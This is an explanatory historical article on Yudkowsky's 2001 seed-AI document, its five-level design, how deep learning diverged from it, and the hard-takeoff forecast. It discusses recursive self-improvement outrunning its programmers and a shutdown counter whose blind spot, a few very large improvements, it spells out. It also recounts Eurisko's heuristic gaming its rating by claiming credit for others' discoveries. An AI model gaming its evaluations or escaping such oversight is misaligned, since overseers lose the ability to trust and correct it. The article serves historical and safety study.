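# Yudkowsky's 2001 "General Intelligence and Seed AI" and its hard-takeoff forecast

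## The document's origin, versions and withdrawal

*General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI) is a document of short-book length in which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out how to build an artificial intelligence that could understand and repeatedly rewrite its own program until it was smarter than any human. Its subtitle was *Creating Complete Minds Capable of Open-Ended Self-Improvement*. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky was research fellow, released it on 18 May 2001, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Institute's Wikipedia article at the time. By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky had replaced the document with a longer paper and had given up the plan to build such a machine as soon as possible. He still believed that such a machine, once built, could improve itself very fast.

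Yudkowsky was 21 when GISAI came out. He had never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He worked out many of his ideas in public, on mailing lists for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. He met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on one of them, the Extropy chat list, and the two founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta on 22 July 2000. They used "Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. In spring 2001, the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology, carried an announcement in which the Singularity Institute said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by having its staff design, develop and teach the first AI to surpass humans.

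### Seed AI and its ancestors

The argument behind the project dates to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

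Good's argument began with a machine already beyond human ability, so he did not need to explain how anyone would build one. Yudkowsky proposed seed AI as a way to do so. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term and defined it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both its code and its architecture. A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a person. It redesigns itself to be somewhat more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or can invent nanotechnology, with which it could make whatever it needed next.

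The idea of starting with a limited mind was also old. Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then educate it. It also quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who in 1966 expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves.

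This process is called recursive self-improvement. Plenty of software improves itself in some sense, but Yampolskiy reserves "recursive" for a system that also gets better at improving itself, and illustrates the difference with a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Running that program on its own code might yield, say, a 20% gain the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Adding hardware does not count either. A system that buys more memory is no better at improving itself, though one that engineers a faster kind of memory might be. Recursive self-improvement depends on each improvement making the next one easier to find, by enough to offset the tendency for easy improvements to be found first.

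J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy cites, raised an objection to the seed in particular. He argued that a system might need more than human ability before it could begin recursive self-improvement, in which case a program that starts below human level could never begin. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement in 2015.

Yudkowsky did have something like a partial example in Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko used rules of thumb, called heuristics, such as "look at the extreme cases", and stored them in the same form as the concepts it reasoned about. It could therefore apply its heuristics to the heuristics themselves, altering or combining them and giving higher ratings to the ones that led to useful results. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for the national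 tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and won with a swarm of small, slow, heavily armed ships. He won again the next year under changed rules.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called Eurisko "the best existing example of a seed AI" and credited it with promising work in fields from games to chip design. He counted work as promising if the program did at least one thing that no human had done. He thought a thousand programmers would have been playing with Eurisko if Lenat had released the source code.

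Eurisko had obvious limits. Lenat guided it closely and claimed most of the credit for the Traveller victory. One heuristic earned a high rating by listing itself as co-creator of other heuristics' discoveries. Eurisko's self-improvement never led to a takeoff. Lenat decided that such programs lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and he spent the following decades writing that knowledge down by hand in a project called Cyc. Yudkowsky still kept Eurisko's mechanism as one component among many. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message posted eleven weeks after the document's release, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed that heuristics would be improving heuristics "a la Eurisko" in the background while programmers assembled the rest of the mind.

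### From *Coding a Transhuman AI* to GISAI

The text began as a digression from a 1998 argument in which Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, disputed the claim that an AI with human ability would lead to one far beyond it. Yudkowsky began listing every principle that would affect such an AI's path and realised that the list needed its own page. On 7 September, aged 18, he posted a 210-kilobyte version that was about half finished. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky 1998) listed several alternative titles, including *How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps*.

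The table of contents for the finished parts listed seed AIs and "domdules" (domain modules, each specialised for one kind of problem), then symbols, memory, self-awareness and goals. In one heading, Yudkowsky ruled out "Asimov Laws", the fixed rules of conduct that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He was defending a forecast before he had a design, and he worked out the design to defend that forecast.

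Readers soon asked whether Yudkowsky had started building a seed AI. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), he called the project his life's goal, but said he first had to make sure there would be an Internet capable of running such an AI and a community of programmers capable of coding it.

Yudkowsky announced a rewritten text on 18 May 2000, exactly a year before GISAI. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The new version was shorter, at 180 kilobytes. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for the Foresight Institute's readers, he described the finished sections as complete in themselves and said he expected to extend the paper considerably.

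The emphasis had also moved towards general intelligence, with self-modification as a further problem. A month later, in *Re: A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness* (2000), Yudkowsky explained that the point was a "functional decomposition of intelligence". He wanted to divide the mind into parts whose jobs were clear enough that programmers would know what they were doing as they wrote each line. The method did not specify which layers people would code and which the system would learn.

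By 12 April 2001 the text had reached version 2.2 under the old title. In that day's thread, a reader, Jim Fehlinger, complained that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky thought intelligence was made of language or produced language as a by-product, since he saw vague hints of both. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* (2001) that this presumably made him a "post-post-cognitivist". Five weeks later the Institute released GISAI. It is almost certainly the next revision of that text under a more sober title, since the interval is so short and the subject is plainly the same.

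The Institute seems to have divided the material at about the same time. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky linked to chapters on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and their web addresses placed them inside *Coding a Transhuman AI*. On 15 June 2001 the Institute published a separate companion book, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), about what an AI should want. GISAI covered how to build one. According to the milestones message, GISAI had a part headed "Concepts" that described an operation for matching things one to one, which Yudkowsky meant to use to give an AI the idea of "three billiard balls".

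### Replacement

GISAI was current for less than a year. The Institute released its successor, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI), as a draft in April 2002. The 2005 Wikipedia article gives the date as 7 April; Yudkowsky (2002) announced it to the mailing list on 21 April. The draft was 382 kilobytes, more than twice the length of version 2.0a. It began with the conceptual foundations of the field, then divided intelligence into five levels, and ended with the advantages an AI might have over a human mind, chiefly self-improvement.

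Yudkowsky wrote LOGI as a chapter for an academic collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, which didn't appear until 2007, five years after he wrote the chapter. The Wikipedia article describes LOGI as a more thoroughly developed version of GISAI's theory, so at this stage GISAI was out of date simply because Yudkowsky had written something fuller.

Yudkowsky was already used to marking his own work as out of date. At the head of *The Plan to Singularity* he placed a notice that since July 2000 "much of this document has become obsolete". The plan had called for an open-source project and a whole industry around it, but he now expected a private team to build a seed AI in three stages. Work on the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, GISAI's immediate ancestor, had persuaded him that the job might need fewer resources than he had thought. The notice did not concern any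 fault in the AI design. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people* (2001) he added that everyone on the team would need a deep understanding to code an AI, which left little that outside volunteers could usefully do.

The Institute showed signs of doubt about the theory the next year, when it dropped Flare, a new programming language for seed AI, less than twelve months after launching it in July 2001. According to the Wikipedia article, its analysts had decided that inventing a language for the purpose reflected "an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". Yudkowsky also grew more critical of his work from this period, and eventually advised readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to have the same name. That includes GISAI but not LOGI, which missed the cutoff by a few months.

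### Why he stopped trying to build it

Yudkowsky explained the larger change in September 2008, in a series of autobiographical posts now on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, of 19 September, describes his views as a teenager in the 1990s. He had reasoned that if anything is truly right, a mind much smarter than ours would discover it and act on it. On that view, nobody needed to design an AI's goals, and only speed mattered. Looking back, he thought he had been confused about what morality was and had based his plan on that confusion.

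By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer relied on that reasoning. In the milestones message he insisted that the work on Friendliness be finished, or at least structurally complete, before rapid self-improvement began. But he still treated it as one task among several in building the AI. In February 2002, in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, he guessed that 80% of the work of building a seed AI would be general intelligence, 10% making it improve itself and 10% making it Friendly.

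Yudkowsky changed his view late that year. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, published on 25 September 2008, describes how he came to think of an AI as an optimisation process, a physical system that steers the future towards some narrow set of outcomes. Such a system has no innate good sense that would let it review its instructions and work out what its designers should have asked for. If they want it to correct their mistakes, they have to design it to do so, and they can make mistakes in that design too.

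In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, of 30 September, Yudkowsky recalls going back to his 1997 AI proposals with this in mind and seeing what they would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out. He had never had code ready to run, but he did not accept that as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write it. He also saw that for six years he had been adjusting his opinions without changing his plans, so he stopped. He would have to tell people that he was not ready to write code and did not yet know how to do this safely. He knew this would lower his standing among AI researchers, who respected working projects.

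Yudkowsky wrote these recollections six years later, using himself as a cautionary example, and his change of mind may have been less sharp than he describes. The dated messages fit his account reasonably well, though. In February he put Friendliness at a tenth of the effort, so he had not yet concluded that it must come before everything else.

In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky repudiates the rush to build. He had replaced GISAI's design while he still meant to go ahead, and his technical objections to the whole approach are a separate argument. He never withdrew the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's argument and quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg on the "notable lack of models" of how such an explosion could occur, a gap that Yudkowsky wanted people to fill. On his website he advises readers to "forget the word" Singularity,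 which has picked up too many other meanings, and then restates the claim that technology will soon, on a historical scale, produce minds smarter than ours. Keeping the forecast was a large part of why he gave up the plan. If an AI improved slowly, people could hope to notice wrong goals and fix them, but Yudkowsky did not expect to have the time.

The Institute changed course more slowly than Yudkowsky did. In May 2004 it published *Collective Volition*, a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, and a job description for seed AI programmers. In 2005 it still tentatively planned to use C++ or Java for a full-scale building effort, which never began. By 2013, when it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, much of its research was mathematical. In a report that year on what they called tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined how an AI that rewrites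 itself could trust its successor's reasoning, given that a formal system of the usual kind cannot prove its own soundness. This was a problem for seed AI, although they were no longer trying to build one. By 2023–2024 the organisation had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and it turned to governance and public communication. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the Institute's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

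## The proposed design and how later AI was built

Yudkowsky described the design most fully in LOGI, the 2002 successor to GISAI. He used the same building blocks and some of the same operations in messages from April and August 2001, shortly before and after GISAI's release, so the core of the theory was in place by then. Some of LOGI's arguments and examples may be newer.

### Many parts and no single principle

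Yudkowsky started from the premise that no single principle produces intelligence. He thought a mind consisted of many interdependent parts, often specialised for jobs inside the mind rather than tasks in the world. He compared such parts to the heart, which cannot chase prey but supplies oxygen to the parts of the body that do.

His main reason was evolution. Natural selection keeps whatever helps immediately and builds on it, whether or not the result is simple or general. Over time this produces many interlocking adaptations. Nearly everyone in a species must share them, or they would rarely occur together. If five genes for parts of the eye each occurred independently in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery all humans share and ignore the small differences that make one person cleverer than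 another.

Yudkowsky thought AI research had suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one idea such as logic or parallelism would explain everything. He believed its standard tools had caught on because a programmer could build each one separately, without first building a memory or a sense of sight. One such tool was the neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its outputs fit a set of examples. He called neural networks "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent. In his view, a programmer with enough computing power could train one on any problem where small adjustments led towards a solution, but the result would be a tool and not a mind.

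Yudkowsky concluded more from the argument from evolution than it supports. It gives good reason to expect the human brain to have many parts, but it doesn't show that engineers must design such parts themselves. A simple process might produce them if it ran for long enough, as natural selection did.

Yudkowsky wanted to take a different route from evolution, which produced very complex animals first and general intelligence last. Human designers can plan ahead, so he proposed building a crude version of every necessary part at once. The result would be a "complete but imbecilic mind" that could help build itself as soon as it had any intelligence to contribute.

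### The five levels

Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program high-level thinking directly and leave out the processes underneath it. He imagined researchers who don't know how a computer adds trying to build an adding program by storing facts, such as that twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven. They would need about eighteen billion billion entries to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, while a circuit that works on the digits needs none. He thought many AI programs stored knowledge of hamburgers in the same hopeless way, as a label linked to other labels. If all the labels were renamed at random, nobody could tell which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair".

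His alternative had five levels, each made from the one below.

**Code** is what the programmers write, and it runs everything else. Yudkowsky wanted it to contain no facts or rules of reasoning, and thought a developer's most important skill was "knowing what not to program". The code would still be hard to write because processors work differently from brains. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections that operate at once, each sending at most 200 signals a second, whereas a processor in 2002 took billions of steps a second, mostly one after another. A brain might compare a scene with every stored memory at once, but a computer would need another method, perhaps grouping similar memories in advance. Code is also brittle, since changing one random bit will often crash a program but usually makes a neural network only slightly worse.

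**Sensory modalities** receive raw data about the AI's surroundings. Each has layers of feature detectors that pass what they find up to the concept level. In vision, the early layers find edges and the later ones find whole objects. A modality also has to run in reverse, so that the idea of an object can produce a mental image of one. Yudkowsky advised starting with artificial senses for program code, a 100-by-100 Go board, or a simulated world of billiard balls, rather than with human-like vision. He expected programmers to write these senses by hand.

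Yudkowsky thought a modality's main job was to perceive a thing as the same when conditions change. He took the idea from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. Describing how natural surfaces reflect light takes five to seven numbers, but the human eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. Natural daylight varies in three ways, so three kinds are enough to keep an object's colour looking constant from noon to sunset.

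**Concepts** come from experiences that share some feature. Suppose an AI is testing which objects open a lock and notices that the successful ones have similar colours. It stores the centre and spread of that colour cluster as its concept of red. The stored pattern must let the AI recognise red things and also imagine a red lemon without losing the lemon's edges and texture. The AI must also be able to learn the pattern from experience with a reasonable amount of computation. Yudkowsky considered each requirement hard and called meeting them all at once the fundamental challenge. He offered no general solution, and the clustering in this example works only for features that a modality already detects.

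**Thoughts** combine stored concepts for a single occasion. In April 2001 Yudkowsky gave the example of "green hotdog", where "hotdog" produces an image and "green" then modifies it. The new image prompts further thoughts. In LOGI he divided this into processes that suggest thoughts and processes that check whether a suggestion matters, for instance because it relates to an open question.

**Deliberation** is a sequence of such thoughts that aims to explain, predict or plan something, and it produces decisions and new knowledge. Because it isn't a fixed procedure, it can continue after a failure. An AI considering the sentence "This sentence is false" might repeat the same reasoning for a while, notice the repetition, and start thinking about that instead.

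### A sense for code

The important modality for a seed AI was the one for code, since the AI would have to work on its own program. Yudkowsky (2000) described this modality in *What is a codic cortex?*, a year before GISAI. People read a program line by line and reason about what it ought to do, whereas an AI with a codic cortex would perceive the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice that a line uses a memory address without checking that the address is valid, much as an eye notices an edge. One way to achieve this was to run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of its behaviour.

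The codic cortex would supply perceptions from which the higher levels could form concepts and, eventually, designs, but it would not write anything itself. By this standard, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no sense for chess, because it searched through positions without detecting what recurred among them.

In LOGI, Yudkowsky proposed a test using the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the two before it. An iterative program keeps the latest two numbers, adds them, and repeats. The instructions look quite different, and Yudkowsky asked which features would let an AI perceive both as "the same piece of code", just as people see that a chess pawn is the same pawn when it tilts.

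The test is harder than it looks because the programs give the same answer but do very different amounts of work. To find the fiftieth Fibonacci number, the simplest recursive version calls itself tens of billions of times, while the loop does about fifty additions. Most programmers would call these two algorithms for one function. An AI improving its own code would need to recognize that they compute the same function, yet give great weight to the difference in work. No method can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they compute the same function, but Yudkowsky did not require that. He thought a modality that handled all conceivable code equally well was probably detecting the wrong features, since human vision also works only on the kinds of scenes found in the world.

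Yudkowsky never specified the right features. *Sensory modality for code*, a later LessWrong post, tries to. It begins with a robot-soccer camera, whose software turns pixels into positions and discards the robots' texture. The equivalent for code might replace groups of instructions with boxes labelled by what they do, then group the boxes. The writer cannot work out how to produce the labels, because shortening a program is fairly easy but separating its function from its form is hard.

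### From three billiard balls to "number"

In the August 2001 milestones, Yudkowsky planned how to get from hand-written parts to an AI that formed its own concepts. Programmers would first get the parts working separately, then make them all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. They would choose this thought in advance and debug the system until it appeared. The machinery had to be general, so they could not write code for that thought alone.

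His example was a symbol for "three billiard balls". The AI recalls a stored image of three balls and pairs each one with a different ball in front of it. If no balls are left over in either group, there are three.

A built-in counter would be much simpler. Yudkowsky explained in LOGI, using "five", why he didn't want one. A counter for balls can't count groups of balls, or events in another modality, or the AI's own thoughts, unless a programmer foresaw each case. The AI can't take it apart either. With the pairing method, it could allow leftovers among the balls in view and get "at least three", or allow them in the remembered image and get "at most three". (LOGI has these two the wrong way round.)

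The milestones for symbols ran as follows.

| What has to happen | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| The system gets a symbol for "three billiard balls" | Programmers write it |
| It gets symbols for "three sets of four billiard balls" and for quantities across different senses | Programmers extend the hand-made set |
| It gets a symbol for "number", once "three" and "four" exist | Programmers write it |
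| It loses "three" and forms "three billiard balls" again | The AI, following a script |
| It forms "three billiard balls" in a simulated world where the idea is obvious and useful | The AI alone |
| It forms "three billiard balls", then "three" | The AI, following a script |
| It does the same in the simulated world | The AI alone |
| It forms "number" | The AI alone |

Yudkowsky expected the last step to be extremely difficult. He also made two guesses, without dates, about when the AI could learn tic-tac-toe. His optimistic guess was that it could learn the game with hand-made symbols from the second row and a few scripted thoughts with blanks to fill in, as long as it could already string thoughts together without a script. His other guess was that it would first need to have formed "three billiard balls" on its own and have enough scripted thoughts to make plans at about the level of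 "See Spot run". A beginner can write a tic-tac-toe program in an afternoon, so the achievement would have been learning the game with general-purpose machinery.

Even if the design worked, the AI could learn the wrong concept. In LOGI, Yudkowsky imagined a lesson in which the AI chooses between groups of balls and passes after ten correct choices in a row. With two options, it has one chance in 1,024 of passing by luck. But it might notice that looking at five balls always takes the same time, and learn "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" instead of "five". Psychologists had made a similar mistake with infants who seemed to be counting shapes but were responding to the total length of the shapes' outlines. People who train neural networks now often run into this problem.

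### Deep learning took another route

The Singularity Institute never built the five levels, and the systems that did acquire broad abilities developed from the neural networks Yudkowsky had called merely generic. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) attribute the surge in general capabilities mainly to training large, multipurpose networks, called foundation models, on data from across the internet. Ngo (2023), in *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, likewise credits scaling up simple algorithms more than deeper theoretical understanding.

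The clearest early case was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and increasing size continued to bring benefits, although many people, including the essay's author, had expected them to diminish.

A language model begins as a network with more or less random connections. During training it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections an enormous number of times to make the correct continuation more likely. Developers do not write a symbol for "three" or build a sense for code. The training text includes programs, and developers can train the model further by rewarding code that passes tests.

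Training a network to predict text is a generic method, but it produced fairly general abilities because the problem was broad enough. The text includes arithmetic, arguments, stories and software, and a network predicts all of it better if it picks up something of how each works. In LOGI's terms, such a network should have been a tool for the single task of predicting text. Yudkowsky's qualification about available computing power also mattered a great deal, since that power grew by many orders of magnitude.

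Yudkowsky's red lemon example shows specifically what he missed. He could see how to train a network to recognise red, but saw "no equally obvious teaching procedure" for applying red to an image while preserving everything else. He thought a special representation for concepts would probably be far more practical than generically trained networks. Developers later found that they could teach this by adding random noise to captioned pictures and training a network to remove it. Networks trained this way can draw a red lemon with its texture intact, or a triangular light bulb, another of his examples.

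Later AI learned even its modalities from data, though Yudkowsky had considered them the best candidates for hand-coding. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, which learned its own layers of visual features, easily won a major image-recognition contest against systems that relied on features people had designed.

Some of LOGI fits deep learning well. Yudkowsky insisted that an AI learn concepts from messy experience, and he understood why a system that degrades gradually is easier to train than one that crashes. He treated gradual degradation as a property of brains that programmers would struggle to reproduce in their code. Deep learning researchers had much less of that code to write, because training produces most of the system. LOGI's premise that intelligence has many parts may also be partly true of trained networks. Researchers who look inside them do find components with specialised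 jobs, but these came from training.

### What Yudkowsky said afterwards

In LOGI's conclusion, Yudkowsky conceded that the paper gave "a descriptive rather than a constructive account" of intelligence. He had described what the parts of a mind should do but not how to build them. Much was missing, since everything above the concept level depended on a representation he didn't have. He intended to try building a mind as soon as the Institute had the money, though he warned that this might leave him less time to fix the gaps in the paper.

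Yudkowsky later came to view AI as an optimisation process, which meant a designer had to know which outcomes a system would steer towards and whether it would still steer towards them after rewriting itself. This exposed another weakness in the design, because a list of levels can't answer either question. The Institute's later work on self-modifying systems started from formal definitions and proofs, whereas LOGI had borrowed from cognitive psychology.

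Yudkowsky has conceded a little on deep learning. In late 2021, he and Ngo discussed whether GPT-3's abilities were evidence against Yudkowsky's view and for that of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he thought was close to Christiano's. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic, had put great weight on scaling. In his exchanges with Christiano that autumn, Yudkowsky volunteered another result as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He thought that, if the result was real, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

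These remarks were about how suddenly AI improves, and he could have been right about that even if his design was wrong. He has also said that deep learning's success showed reality to be even further from Robin Hanson's view than his own view was. Hanson, an economist, expected progress to come from accumulating many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky's claim is fair with regard to hand-entered knowledge, but less convincing with regard to LOGI, where he too had expected progress to require many separately designed parts.

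### Resemblance without descent

Current reasoning models resemble Yudkowsky's design in that they write out a long series of steps before they answer and can notice a mistake and change course. This is close to what he meant by deliberation, but the models mostly do it in ordinary language. Yudkowsky thought an AI could think without any human language, and that real conversation with people might come much later in its development. Language models learned language first and developed explicit reasoning from it.

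The other is programming, where Yudkowsky expected an AI with a sense for code to beat people before it matched them generally. Models did become strong programmers early. He argued that people are bad at programming because evolution never prepared them for it, but the models' strength comes more from the huge supply of code to learn from and the ease of checking whether a program works.

There is no sign that either development came from GISAI or LOGI. Both came from neural-network research, for reasons that researchers found by experiment. The same seems true of a system much closer to a seed AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes coding agents that modify themselves, with an archive of earlier versions to branch from. The name refers to a theoretical self-rewriting program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in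 2003. The agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. They rewrote the tools and procedures around a language model but did not change the model itself.

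## How self-improvement was expected to produce a hard takeoff

In the milestones message of August 2001, Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as beginning when an AI starts a course of self-improvement that needs no significant further help from people and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He added that the term did not refer to an AI's first change to its own code. Eurisko had changed its own code about twenty years earlier and had stalled.

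The August definition doesn't specify a speed. In June, in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had defined a hard takeoff by its length, as a rise from human level or below to far above it "over the course of days or hours". An AI that improved itself unaided for ten years would meet the August definition but not the June one. The difference probably didn't trouble him, because he thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" was the most likely outcome. He also thought it was the outcome that safety work should prepare for.

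### Three stages and a deadline

Yudkowsky divided the path to takeoff into three overlapping stages. In stage one, programmers work towards general intelligence while simple heuristics adjust the system without understanding it. In stage two, the AI applies its general intelligence to itself, learning how its design works and rewriting itself in machine code, the instructions a processor runs. In stage three, people mostly teach. They bring the AI's skills, especially in design, up to human level, or give it more hardware, until the AI surpasses them. He expected this stage to go faster than the earlier work because explaining something to an AI should take less time than programming it.

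Yudkowsky's best guess was that takeoff would begin after the AI could think in a broadly human way but "significantly before" it matched people overall. He thought a cautious forecaster should assume that even human-style thought would not arrive until stage three and would require a great deal of work, while someone designing safety measures should assume that takeoff could begin in stage two or even stage one. *Creating Friendly AI* explains why these assumptions differ using the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will cross, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks.

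Yudkowsky could not rule out an early takeoff because he knew what would be enough for one but not the minimum it required. He thought he could build many of the abilities people use to think, but an AI with advantages people lack might not need all of them to take off.

This uncertainty determined when safety work had to be done. Yudkowsky argued that takeoff becomes possible when the AI has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its code, and that neither depends on how much it has learned about being Friendly. Takeoff might therefore become possible before the programmers were ready, and afterwards the AI would not need them. By the time the AI moved into machine code, or showed real creativity in modelling itself, it had to have all the machinery for learning and correcting its goals, even if it had not yet learned much. The remaining work on Friendliness had to be finished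 before takeoff.

Yudkowsky's fallback was a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that could take off agrees to wait while the programmers catch up. A primitive AI could not understand the reasons for waiting, so he proposed a counter that tracked its improvements. For example, if the system normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it would alert the programmers and shut down after 50,000 in 24 hours. It had to check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine might improve a great deal within an hour. He acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements.

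Yudkowsky said that even an early system like Eurisko had posed a real, though tiny, risk of a hard takeoff when Lenat switched it on. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but as far as he knew, nobody had considered the equivalent question about Eurisko.

### Improving the improver

LOGI explains most clearly why Yudkowsky expected something new from a seed AI. It distinguishes weak self-improvement, in which a fixed process works on a growing store of material, from strong self-improvement, in which the gains directly improve the process that produces them. Human culture is an example of the weak kind. Its growth has accelerated because each piece of knowledge makes others easier to find, but human brains have hardly changed in 50,000 years. Evolution also remained a fixed process as it produced increasingly intelligent apes.

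Suppose an AI improves the code that retrieves its memories. It can then recall relevant facts more quickly, which makes it a slightly better programmer, and it may notice a flaw in the retrieval code that it had missed before. Yudkowsky was clear that a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third. At first the AI would be responsible for only a few small parts of itself, so the effects of these repeated improvements would be tiny compared with the work of its programmers. As it took over more of its own design, it could apply each gain in intelligence to more parts of itself.

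Yudkowsky described how a self-improving system might run out of things to improve. An optimising compiler, which speeds up other programs, soon exhausts its fixed set of tricks. A program that searches for improvements can find more with more computing power, but each further step requires exponentially more. A better AI could always find some minor improvements, though it would still rely on people for the major ones. Eventually, its own improvements might make it intelligent enough to find possibilities it could not see before.

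The next stage is open-ended self-improvement. Yudkowsky compared it to a ladder on which an AI at each rung can see enough improvements to reach the next, and to a line of dominoes, where the outcome depends less on the size of the first than on the spacing of the others. These comparisons explain what takeoff requires, but they give no reason to think the rungs or dominoes are close enough together. He admitted in LOGI that "we have no idea" where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast it would go.

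### What machines would have that people lack

Yudkowsky thought an AI would have several advantages in improving itself. One was that processors carry out sequential steps far faster than the brain does. An AI would have to use much of this speed to imitate the brain's parallel work, but he thought it could still do simple, routine thinking orders of magnitude faster than a person. It could also inspect and change itself at every level, whereas people can think about their thoughts but cannot adjust how they form memories, let alone rewire particular neurons.

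Yudkowsky also thought an AI would not get bored. Compilers already did better than most human programmers at fine adjustments, simply because they applied far more effort to them, and he expected an AI to bring the same persistence to higher-level design. He expected programming to be an early strength because of this persistence and the codic cortex.

Yudkowsky also compared hardware growth with human brain evolution. He noted that brain size relative to body size tripled over about five million years of evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also grew to twice the size expected for a primate with a brain our size, making a sixfold increase in total. Computing power per dollar was then doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a sixfold gain takes about 2.58 doublings, or 46.5 months, which matches Yudkowsky's figure of 3.9 years.

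The comparison has limited value because the size of a brain region and the price of computing are different quantities, and nobody knew how much intelligence six times the computing power would add. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence was "more software than hardware". He also wrote that a person might have between a million and several hundred million times the processing power of a 2002 personal computer. At 18 months per doubling, closing a millionfold gap takes 30 years, and closing a hundred-millionfold gap takes 40. An AI project could shorten the wait by about ten years by buying a hundred times as much computing power, and Yudkowsky suggested that an impressive result might attract enough money for hundreds of times as much. To succeed much before 2020, the project would still have needed a very large computer or a program far more efficient than the brain.

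In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also argued that because hardware was getting cheaper, the longer people took to discover how to build an AI, the more computing power they would have when they succeeded. A less intelligent AI could then take off, and the takeoff would be faster. Slow progress on software could therefore make the takeoff more abrupt.

Yudkowsky also argued that AI would not stop improving at the human level. Human intelligence looks like a natural endpoint because humans were the first species smart enough to ask the question. If intelligence has a limit, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that limit to be the level evolution had recently reached, and a stranger one for it to be the same for neurons and transistors. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling at human level, but a much weaker guide to speed, since an AI might surpass people slowly. It also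 assumes that the AI's abilities have no special connection with ours, which would be less true of an AI that learned mainly by imitating people.

### Whether feedback is enough

Yudkowsky had made a simple calculation of how fast self-improvement could go in 1996. His essay *Staring into the Singularity* starts with computer speeds doubling every two years, then supposes that AIs do the research. Once the machines run twice as fast, they do two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes 12 months. Those after it take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total for these later doublings never exceeds 24 months. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, his extrapolation put the singularity in 2021.

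The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of work. If each improvement instead takes 50% longer than the last, the first ten take 113 years, and the total has no limit. The total can be unlimited even if each improvement takes less time than the last. If the *n*th improvement takes 12/*n* months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, the total eventually exceeds any number of years. Feedback makes improvement faster than it would otherwise be, but it may only partly make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

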